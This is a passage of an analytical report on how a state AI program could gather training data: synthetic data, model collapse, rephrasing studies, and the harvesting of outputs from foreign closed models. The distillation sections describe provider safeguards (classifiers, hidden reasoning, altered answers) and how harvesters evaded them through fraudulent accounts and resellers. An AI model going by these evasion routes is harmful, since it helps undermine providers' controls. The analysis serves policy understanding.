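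Developers of open-weight models could also filter sensitive subjects out of the training data before release, and a latecomer that started from such a model would inherit its gaps. However, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that it is hard to label everything that should be removed from so much text. O'Brien and colleagues think that the difficulty of collecting good text on a specialised subject may be a bigger obstacle to restoring the missing knowledge than the extra computation. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the collection and tests they used, which could deter an individual but is unlikely to deter a government. Such filtering also leaves the model's general abilities intact, so it wouldn't stop a program from building a model that was good at software or AI research.

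### Logs of real users

The logs of a popular chatbot come only from large numbers of people using it for their own purposes, so a state can't get them by ordering its hospitals or ministries to produce them. They show what people ask, how they phrase it and where the answers disappoint them. A coding assistant's logs can also show whether the programmer kept the code or threw it away, which gives the developer a free judgement of the code.

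Developers sometimes pay people to rate chatbot conversations. In her second job for Mercor, Katya rated real users' conversations with a chatbot on whether it had followed instructions and used a suitable tone. Many of the users seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English.

An established state could copy years of such logs from its companies. If the agreement let existing services continue, it could go on collecting new ones. A latecomer would have to start with public samples. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two research collections, each contain about a million conversations between users and AI models, but they are several years old, and many of the models in them are weak by current standards. The state could also offer an open-weight model to its civil servants and students and keep the logs. (A company that relays its users' conversations to a foreign model can collect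 that model's answers as well, which is a form of harvesting.)

Like preference labels, most user logs help a company please the public. Ten million requests for recipes and homework help would do little for a program trying to automate AI research. The program would learn more from watching its own engineers use the model, since they would give it the tasks the state cared about and notice when it failed. But a few hundred engineers would produce far fewer logs than millions of chatbot users and would probably find the model's weaknesses more slowly, which is a real disadvantage for a program trying to surpass every existing model.

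## Synthetic data made inside the program

A program that lacks some kind of data can have an AI model write it. This requires chips and a suitable model, but not a foreign supplier or a large group of experts. Whether the synthetic data can replace the missing data depends on what the program's model can learn from it but not from the program's other text.

### Where the information comes from

The most common method is rephrasing. Suppose a web crawl contains a rambling forum post about a pump that keeps losing pressure. A model could rewrite it as a short encyclopaedia entry, or as a question with a step-by-step answer. The facts come from the original post, and the model makes the wording clearer and the format more useful. It may also add information about pumps from its own training, which helps only if that information is true.

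A developer can also give the model just a topic or an outline and ask for a textbook chapter. Cosmopedia, an open collection from Hugging Face, holds more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories that an open-weight model generated this way. Nearly all the facts in such text come from the generating model's own training, so a model trained on the text can learn almost no facts beyond those. It may still learn faster, because a good chapter brings together material that is spread over hundreds of web pages. However, the chapters may contain invented facts, and they tend to resemble one another.

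Checking a model's output adds information from outside that model. The model writes many candidates, and a program, a person or another model discards the bad ones. If the model solves a problem one time in four and a test picks out the right solution, the test has supplied two bits of information, the amount needed to single out one possibility in four. Two bits is tiny compared with the length of the solution, but the model couldn't have supplied them itself. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gets new information the same way.

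### The model-collapse argument

A common objection to synthetic data is that models get worse when they are trained on their own output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Their theory concerns a chain of models, each trained only on text generated by the previous one.

Rare things disappear first. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain fact, and each model writes a million documents for its successor. Even if every model reproduces all frequencies perfectly, the chance that the first million documents leave the fact out is

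(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

Once the fact is lost, it never returns, because no later model sees the original documents. The chance that it is lost by the tenth generation is about 84%. Real models also make mistakes in learning, which add up over the generations. Shumailov and colleagues proved that, for a simple statistical model, the variety of the output eventually shrinks to nothing.

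Their experiment on a language model had a milder result. They trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it continue every passage, and trained the next generation on the continuations. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models' error on real articles rose at first and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When they kept a random tenth of the original text in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

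Schaeffer and colleagues found eight different definitions of collapse in 28 papers, which explains some of the confusion. In one case, two groups disagreed about the same graph, which showed an image generator's error doubling over five rounds and then leveling off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic forecasts depend on unrealistic conditions, chiefly that developers delete all their real data after every round, but they do take the loss of rare material seriously.

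### Keeping real text and checking the output

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers keep their old data as they add synthetic data. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the next model did worse, and by the eighth round one model was writing phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". Later models did as well as the first or slightly better if they trained on the old and new stories together.

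They also proved a version of this for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If each round replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so after ten rounds it is ten times as large. If the data accumulate, the error is at most the first round's error multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This sum never exceeds 1.64, however many rounds there are, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total.

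Keeping real data doesn't always prevent all damage. In the same paper, an image generator trained on faces still got slowly worse, and its later faces lost details such as glasses. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. The disagreement is probably partly about definitions again, since a strict definition counts any loss compared with training on real data alone as collapse. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proved for simplified models that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or developers keep them. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model, repeated training stays stable if the ratio of human to synthetic data is above a threshold.

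A secret program could easily meet these conditions. It would hold trillions of tokens of public human text and could mix any amount of it into its synthetic data. It would also have little reason to train a long chain of models, each on the previous one's output. Collapse is a bigger worry for companies that keep collecting new web pages and can't tell which ones a model wrote.

A model trained on another model's output can outperform it if the output is checked first. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), one model generated answers to arithmetic problems and a second model trained on them. With 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times the generator's own training set, the second model did worse than the generator. With a perfect check, its accuracy nearly doubled and exceeded the generator's. It needed only a weak check to outperform the generator, one scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5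 means choosing answers at random and 1 means perfect.

A poor check limits how far this can go. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of training on its own checked output, its digits looked about as good as those of a generator trained on 60,000 real ones. However, their mathematical analysis predicts that a model trained this way drifts towards what the checker scores as correct, including its mistakes. Unless the checker is perfectly reliable, the early gains level off and may reverse.

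### What rephrased text adds to pretraining

The experiments on collapse mostly used tiny models and many rounds. For a secret program, the effect of synthetic text in a single large pretraining run matters more. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest study of this, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained over a thousand models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, and compared ordinary web text with rephrased web text, synthetic textbooks and various mixtures.

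Mixtures of synthetic and web text did best. At the larger data sizes, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text. Textbooks alone were clearly worse, though a mixture with one third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens. For rephrased text, the best share settled at around 30%.

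The speed-up was measured against unfiltered web text. Rewriting messy pages gives some of the same benefit as removing them, and filtering alone can save a lot of computation, so a program that already filtered its text well would gain less from rewriting.

The same problem affects the largest claim for synthetic text. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025) describes BeyondWeb, a rephrasing method from the data-curation company DatologyAI. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 23 billion tokens of a BeyondWeb mixture matched one trained on 180 billion tokens of lightly filtered web text, a 7.7-fold speed-up. Against the best synthetic text in Nvidia's open collection, the speed-up was 2.7-fold. Some of that may not come from better rephrasing, since DatologyAI also chose its own high-quality pages to rephrase.

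The way the synthetic text was written made a big difference. Having a model continue existing web pages was hardly better than repeating the pages. DatologyAI got more from filling gaps in the web's coverage, for example by turning articles into conversations, which make up only 2.7% of web text. The company also found that simple summaries of web pages could match text generated from prompts, as in Cosmopedia, as training data. This suggests that much of the benefit of synthetic textbooks comes from packing facts more densely.

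Rephrasing can also stretch a small collection. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, gave models only a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. Their system, SynPro, uses reinforcement learning to train a small rewriter, rewarding it for writing well, staying faithful to the source and producing text that the main model hasn't yet learned. For a 400-million-parameter model with 0.8 billion tokens of real text, using SynPro was equivalent to having 5.2 times as much unique text as repeating the real text was. Across three model sizes, the figure ranged from 3.4 to 5.2.

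The faithfulness reward is meant to exclude outside knowledge, so most of the gain should come from learning the same documents more thoroughly. Like the methods for repeating text, this would help a secret program most with small collections, such as hospital records or text in a small national language.

### Whether rephrasing still helps large models

The studies disagree most about large models. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, predict that paraphrasing becomes useless for models with 7 billion parameters or more, or when a model already has four times the text the Chinchilla rule gives. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and measured how much fresh text each paraphrased token was worth. The value of extra paraphrases fell as their number grew, until more of them added nothing. They fitted a formula for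 this ceiling:

R = K × (D/N)^−1.52 × N^−1.30

R is the most that unlimited paraphrasing can add, as a multiple of the original text. D is the number of real tokens, N is the number of parameters and K is a constant. At 20 tokens per parameter, R is about 0.7 for a 600-million-parameter model, so unlimited paraphrasing is worth at most about 70% more text. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it is worth at most 3% more.

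Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They predicted from small runs that the best share of rewritten text would rise from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. They then trained 22-billion-parameter models at 10^22 FLOP. The model trained on 32% rewritten text had an average prediction error of 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for one trained on natural text alone.

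Their detailed results reduce the conflict. About a third of the improvement came from one of the 16 test collections, which contained computer code. The natural training text was a set of educational web pages with little code in it, but the rewriting model had been trained on a lot of code. On two test collections of ordinary web pages, the model trained on rewritten text was slightly worse. For mathematics and code, the best mixture had no natural text, probably for the same reason. So the large model's gains seem to come mainly from what the rewriting model had learned in its own training, whereas Qin and colleagues were measuring how much more a model can learn from the same documents.

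Roberts and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the rewriter had very little information beyond what was in the text. They limited all the models to 5 billion tokens of real text, and each rewriter was as large as the model trained on its rewrites. Models with up to 3 billion parameters still did better with rewrites than with any amount of repetition. But a 3-billion-parameter model had less than two tokens of real text per parameter, and at that ratio Qin's formula also predicts a large benefit, equal to nearly four times the original text. Both studies are consistent with the idea that rephrasing helps when text is very scarce for the size of the model.

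Results from *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026), an earlier system by the researchers who built SynPro, also suggest that the benefit shrinks as models grow. Adding faithful rewrites improved scores by 14.5% for a model with 400 million parameters, 4.7% for one with 1.4 billion and 3.7% for one with 2.8 billion. A simpler method, which asks a model to rewrite pages in the style of Wikipedia, made the largest of the three slightly worse.

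No published experiment comes close to the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The largest run by Roberts and colleagues was a hundred times smaller. Frontier developers do use rephrasing, though. DatologyAI lists Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers have reported using or benefiting from it. A secret program could reasonably expect some saving in computation, especially in mathematics and code, but it shouldn't count on training ten times faster.

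### A training set with no web text

*It's All Training* (2026) describes a more radical approach from the French company PleIAs. The company started with 58,698 articles, mostly from Wikipedia, and had AI models turn them into nearly 80 billion tokens of questions, answers, reasoning and exercises. It used each passage about a hundred times, varying the type of question, the difficulty, the language and the imagined user. In a fifth of the examples, the right response was to refuse, correct the question or admit uncertainty, so that the model wouldn't learn to answer every question confidently.

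Their 600-million-parameter model was trained on a small fraction of the tokens used for Qwen3-0.6B, a Chinese model of similar size, but came within 4.7 points of it on multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on open-ended ones. To separate the effect of the data from that of the design, they trained identical models on Wikipedia and on educational documents. Even after extra training on conversations and test questions, those models scored 16 to 17 points lower on multiple-choice tests.

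PleIAs's good results are compatible with the poor results Kang and colleagues got from pure textbooks, because the two teams tested different things. Kang's team measured how well a model predicts ordinary human text, and training only on textbooks prepares a model badly for that. PleIAs tested its models on answering questions, which its synthetic text trains them to do. The company also varied the format much more, because earlier projects that relied on one style of textbook had ended up with repetitive text.

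A latecomer state using this recipe would still depend on other people's data. The facts come from Wikipedia, and the style of the questions and reasoning comes from existing models, including a frontier model whose examples PleIAs used to train the models that wrote the synthetic data. The models trained on this data also did badly on tests of broad web knowledge, as one would expect with so few articles. The largest had 13 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, so nobody knows whether the approach would produce a frontier model.

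### What the writing costs

Producing synthetic data mainly takes computing time. Generating T tokens with a model that has N active parameters takes about 2NT FLOP, a third of the 6NT needed to train a model of the same size on them. Rephrasing takes about 4NT, because the model must also process the original.

The table shows the computation needed to generate all 1.8 trillion tokens for a 10^24 FLOP run that follows the Chinchilla rule, as a share of the run's own computation.

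| Writer's active parameters | Writing from a prompt | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 7 billion | 2.5% | 5% |
| 37 billion (as in DeepSeek-V3) | 13% | 27% |

A program wouldn't rewrite all of its text. Rephrasing a third of it with a 3-billion-parameter model would add 0.7% to the training compute. A model that small may well be enough. DatologyAI found little benefit from using rewriting models above 3 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues found that large ones weren't necessarily better than ones with about 8 billion. Yu and Xiong got twice the improvement from a 1-billion-parameter model trained to rewrite faithfully as from a 70-billion-parameter model that was only prompted.

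These figures leave out some practical losses. A model writes one token at a time, so its chips can spend more time fetching parameters from memory than calculating, though Roberts and colleagues note that large batches of short texts often avoid this. If writing used the chips as efficiently as training does, a 7-billion-parameter model could rephrase all 1.8 trillion tokens in about 14 hours on a thousand H100 chips. If writing were five times less efficient, it would take three days. The training run itself would take twelve days on the same chips.

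Rephrasing adds proportionally more compute for overtrained models with few active parameters. For the 15-trillion-token run based on Arcee's model, rephrasing a third of the text with a 7-billion-parameter model would add 14% to the compute. The program could avoid some of this by using already published synthetic text, such as the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC.

Checking multiplies the compute needed, because the program also has to generate the attempts it rejects. But checked collections are usually small. Suppose a program wanted 4 billion tokens of correct solutions, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1, and only one attempt in 50 succeeded. It would have to generate 200 billion tokens. With a 37-billion-parameter model, that would take 1.5% of the compute used in a 10^24 FLOP training run.

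So a program with a thousand chips would have enough computing power to generate synthetic data. This would take a few days of computing time, or perhaps a couple of weeks if the program used a large model to write the data, and faster training might make up for that time.

### Downloaded models as writers

A latecomer state probably wouldn't have its own model that could write good training data, but it could download an open-weight one. The provider of a closed model receives every request and may notice unusual ones, but no outsider would receive the requests if the state ran a downloaded model on private chips. The developer also couldn't limit how much text the model generated, and the state could adjust the model for the task.

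The best open-weight models of late 2026 were only a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they took to match closed models' earlier scores. Epoch AI made a similar comparison using its own index of general capability, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made one for computer security. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests.

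| Open-weight model | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | Scores in Raschka's timeline, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (United States) | Scores in Raschka's timeline, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Best available | Epoch AI's general index, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | Computer security, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Best available | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
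| Best available | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Britain's AI Security Institute also found a lag of four to seven months in computer security, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August. The difference between public and private test results suggests that public scores overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Developers may have tuned the models for well-known tests, or the training data may have included the test questions. A reasonable estimate of the lag is therefore three to ten months, depending on the task.

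A state that has downloaded such a model already has its abilities, so training a student model that only equals it would bring little benefit, though the student might be smaller and cheaper to run, or the state might want its own design. For a program that aims to match the best closed models or surpass all existing models, synthetic data is most valuable if the student can outperform the model that generated it.

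### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

A student can do this in some conditions. In the large experiment by Roberts and colleagues, the rewriter was SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The student predicted text better than SmolLM2 on 10 of the 16 test collections, although its training took about a tenth as much computation. It was slightly worse on average, mostly because SmolLM2 predicted code much better.

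The student had advantages that didn't depend on the rewriter. It had 13 times as many parameters, and 68% of its training text was natural. A weak rewriter can help a stronger student because the facts come mainly from the source documents. In the second experiment, each model also outperformed the rewriter of its own size, which had read the same 5 billion tokens once and had far less training. The rewriters had a little outside help, since Roberts and colleagues taught them the task with a thousand documents that a much stronger model had rewritten.

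Checking the synthetic data is the other way to train a student model that outperforms its teacher. In the arithmetic experiments, the students outperformed their teacher because the check removed the teacher's errors from the data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites cases in which training on a checked selection of synthetic data worked better than training on the full human-written dataset. A secret AI program can use the same method for software and mathematics.

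Without fresh documents or a good check, a student is unlikely to get far ahead of the model that writes its training data. It can't learn about a recent discovery from a writer that wasn't trained on it. In areas such as business strategy or the choice of research questions, the only quick check may be another AI model's opinion. In that case, the result from Yi and colleagues suggests that the student will pick up that model's errors.

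The judge therefore matters more than the writer for a program that wants to lead the world. A small, old model may be good enough to rephrase web pages, but a judge needs to recognise work better than anything the program can reliably produce. That is possible in some fields, because judging an answer is often easier than finding one, but the advantage shrinks as the work becomes harder to evaluate.

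An established state would be better placed here. It could use copies of its companies' best closed models, including unreleased ones, to write and judge data. A latecomer would have to rely on open-weight judges and its own experts, and could use better closed models only through their public services.

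## Outputs harvested from foreign models

A program that wants a stronger teacher than any open-weight model has to use a foreign company's closed model. It could send that model many requests through the company's public service and train on the answers without permission. American companies and security agencies accuse several Chinese AI developers of doing this on a very large scale. Those developers were trying to catch up with stronger foreign rivals, so their experience gives some idea of what a secret program could gain from harvesting and what might stop it.

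### What a foreign model can supply

Reinforcement learning can't start on a task that a model never solves. The model can first learn to imitate a stronger model's solutions, and once it succeeds occasionally, reinforcement learning can take over. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, suggests that harvested answers help most when a developer moves into a new field. One example is research physics, where American models are far ahead.

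A stronger model can also judge work, which may be more useful to a program than the text the model writes. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Anthropic's model Claude to grade answers against marking guides, and that Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, used Claude to score and filter training data. Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and improve the design of its models. That last use isn't distillation, but a latecomer with few experienced engineers might value it just as much.

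Harvesting gives the student less information than full access to the teacher would. In the original form of distillation, the student learns the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Commercial services don't reveal enough for this, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so a harvester sees only the text the teacher generates.

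Lambert also calls distillation a shortcut to more computing power, because the teacher runs on the provider's chips. This matters to a company that can't buy enough chips, but a secret program would save little computing power this way. A downloaded model with 37 billion active parameters could write 150 billion tokens using about 10^22 FLOP, or 1% of a training run at the draft agreement's limit. The main reason to harvest outputs would be to get better answers than a downloaded model can give.

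### How providers limit harvesting

Providers try to keep harvesters from getting a model's reasoning, which is the most useful text to harvest. OpenAI doesn't show its models' full reasoning by default. Google used to show Gemini's but now hides it, and Anthropic now shows a summary of Claude's.

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found that summaries of a teacher model's working taught a student model less than the full working did, but generally more than final answers alone. They trained a 3-billion-parameter student on the output of three commercial models. It solved 3% of a set of school mathematics problems after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on the teachers' full working as well. Part of this jump may come from learning how to lay out a solution, because the working helped much less on harder problems, where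 the score rose from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

Providers also run classifiers, which are programs that look for signs of harvesting, such as hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on one narrow task. Each request may look innocent on its own. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. When an account appears to be in an unsupported country or to be reselling access, Anthropic can demand proof of identity and ban users who don't give it.

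Providers can also defend themselves by changing their models' answers. In a September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA (America's signals intelligence agency), CISA (its civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected harvesters receive. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes rewriting answers so that they remain accurate but make poor training material. A provider could also add a watermark, a hidden pattern that helps it recognise a model trained on its output.

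Altered answers can also hurt honest customers. Allouah and colleagues tested two methods on a small open-weight teacher, using a student that adapted its training to the defence. The methods cut the student's score on school mathematics from 56% to 51% and 49%, but they also cut the teacher's score from 87% to 83%. A provider would therefore want to use them only on accounts it suspects, so this defence depends on the classifiers.

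The surest protection is not to sell a model to the public. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to harvest from Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not generally available. Safeguards on particular subjects can also help. Zhipu tried to harvest computer-security skills from Fable, Anthropic's best public model, but gave up and turned to models whose safeguards it considered weaker.

### What the companies disclosed

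Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of Congress that DeepSeek's staff had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google reported attempts to harvest Gemini's outputs.

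That month Anthropic also published the first detailed figures, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

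Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) later reported much larger figures. It describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below assume that the campaigns ran throughout the stated period.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
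| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic watched the companies for different lengths of time, so the totals don't show which one harvested most over the year. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. Even the daily rates may be misleading, since DeepSeek could have been unusually busy in the two weeks Anthropic watched it.

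Anthropic said in June that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American policy group SCSP. The September total of 151 million overlaps with this period, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice. Either Alibaba sent most of the 151 million after 5 June, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

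Some companies used their own customers' conversations. Anthropic says Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with some users of coding tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, but later ran their saved conversations through Claude to produce training data.

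This practice gives a developer realistic questions as well as good answers. Lambert says finding suitable prompts is often the hardest part of building such a training set today. A latecomer with a popular domestic chatbot could get both this way, but it would also send its users' secrets abroad. The conversations that reached Anthropic included working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage from a user Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military.

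Companies can also buy transcripts that others have collected. Some services that resell access to American models save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese developer, trained on transcripts from such vendors. Anthropic also believes MiniMax secretly set up its own reseller to collect them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade harder to stop than direct harvesting. The buyer never has to contact the model's provider, but can't choose the questions.

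These are one company's findings about its competitors, and nobody outside the company has checked the counts. The accounts of OpenAI, Google and the government agencies make it hard to doubt that large-scale harvesting took place, but they are much weaker evidence of how good the models would have been without it.

### How much text the exchanges contain

Anthropic counts exchanges rather than tokens. For the February disclosure, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, with MiniMax taking most of them. That token count per exchange may be reasonable for long coding jobs, but the total could greatly overstate the amount of new text, because an agent usually resends earlier parts of the conversation with each request and the same text may appear in dozens of exchanges.

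The table therefore adds a lower assumption of 1,000 new tokens per exchange. The agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" implies roughly the same figure, although they may not have meant it so precisely.

| Company | At 1,000 tokens each | At 10,000 tokens each | At 25,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 billion | 1.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion |
| Moonshot | 23 billion | 230 billion | 575 billion |
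| DeepSeek (14 days) | 12 billion | 121 billion | 303 billion |

Even the lowest figures are large by the standards of post-training. DeepSeek selected about 4 billion tokens of reasoning traces for R1. Olmo 3, a fully open American model that Lambert worked on, used about 20 billion tokens of example answers. Moonshot's exchanges would contain slightly more than Olmo 3's total, and Alibaba's more than seven times that total.

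The same amounts are small compared with a pretraining collection. DeepSeek trained its largest 2026 model on 33 trillion tokens, over 200 times the low estimate for Alibaba. The high estimate is about twice the 1.8 trillion tokens that the Chinchilla rule gives for a training run at the draft's limit, but much of it would be repeated text. Harvested answers could therefore supply most of the example solutions a program needs, but the model would still have to get its general knowledge from web pages, books and code.

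Some exchanges never become training data. Over ten days in June, Zhipu made more than 3 million exchanges, most of which it used to clean up text it had already harvested. Other companies used Claude to write software or judge answers. The totals are therefore better evidence of how much access the companies had than of how much they learned.

### Whether harvesting is the "core" of Chinese AI development

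The NSA, CISA and FBI call harvesting the "core—not merely a supplement" of the development strategy of six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. They say the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The agencies' account of DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. They say DeepSeek took data from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out after R1. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give.

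The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025. But they also use harvesting to argue that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training costs is misleading. That figure comes from the original V3 report, and models that didn't exist yet can't have lowered the cost. DeepSeek could have harvested from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were already available, but the advisory doesn't show how much DeepSeek took from them or how much they helped.

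The agencies' claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is also doubtful. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee's sarcastic reply that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Moonshot could have added some harvested answers late in training, as MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model shows. But Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3, and Anthropic describes only one attempt to harvest Fable's outputs, by Zhipu.

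The models that Moonshot harvested from include GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. A developer can therefore train on its outputs without access to OpenAI's service.

China's foreign ministry rejects the whole account, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026). In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Tian Feng argues that distillation is a common technique and that Chinese companies advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months after the article. The ministry and Tian deny the charge in general terms but don't explain the traffic that Anthropic traced to particular companies.

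Several American companies also object to treating distillation as suspect. Caixin Global reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter in July asking policymakers to distinguish a standard training method from unauthorised access to data. Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and Meta gives away models, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse.

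Independent researchers mostly think harvesting helps but isn't decisive. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that harvested traces mainly give a model a good starting point and that the big improvements come from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. He works at the AI company Zyphra, which also trains on other models' outputs. He thinks Chinese developers harvest outputs because it's much cheaper than hiring experts, and that they could hire Chinese experts if they lost access.

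Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, by the investor Kevin Xu, also describes harvesting as a way to make up for missing data. Xu visited most of China's leading developers and found no equivalent of the American companies that sell expert work. One team had tried Chinese suppliers and found the quality poor. Xu expected independent companies to depend more on harvesting than developers inside large technology groups, which have plenty of data from their other businesses. Anthropic has since named one of those groups, Alibaba, as the largest harvester it has found, so having other data evidently doesn't keep a developer from harvesting.

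Companies' use of computation is further evidence against the agencies' claim. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that MiniMax and Zhipu use far more computation for experiments than for final training runs. A company that mainly copied its rivals would need fewer experiments. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of general ability severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Guyot (2026), in *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude*, likewise says that distillation saves some costs but doesn't remove the shortage of computing power.

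SCSP's report estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index of general ability fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November. Harvesting could have affected these figures, but so could Chinese engineering and American release dates, so the figures don't show how much harvesting helped. Even SCSP, which wants stronger action against harvesting, warns that "Convergence does not establish causation."

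On the public evidence, harvesting looks like a valuable part of these companies' post-training. Alibaba probably wouldn't have made 151 million exchanges unless they were useful, and Anthropic says the transcripts helped train three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. But the agencies' claim that harvesting is the core of the companies' development goes further than this evidence supports. In February, Anthropic claimed only that Chinese progress depended on it "in significant part". The agencies may have secret evidence for their stronger claim, but their advisory doesn't provide it. News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026) describes a later Reuters review that also left the extent and impact of the practice uncertain.

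### What experiments say about the gain

The best test would be to train two otherwise identical frontier models, one with harvested data and one without. Nobody has published such a test, but smaller experiments answer parts of the question.

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) supports the view that a good teacher can matter more than reinforcement learning. It trained a model to use unfamiliar information in its prompt. The model scored 13.7 before training, 16.9 after reinforcement learning alone, and 22.8 after training on a stronger model's answers. Adding reinforcement learning after that raised the score to 24.6. Training on the stronger model's answers, which Beren treats as a helpful but optional starting point, therefore provided most of the gain. The balance might differ in a frontier model, which gets far more reinforcement learning.

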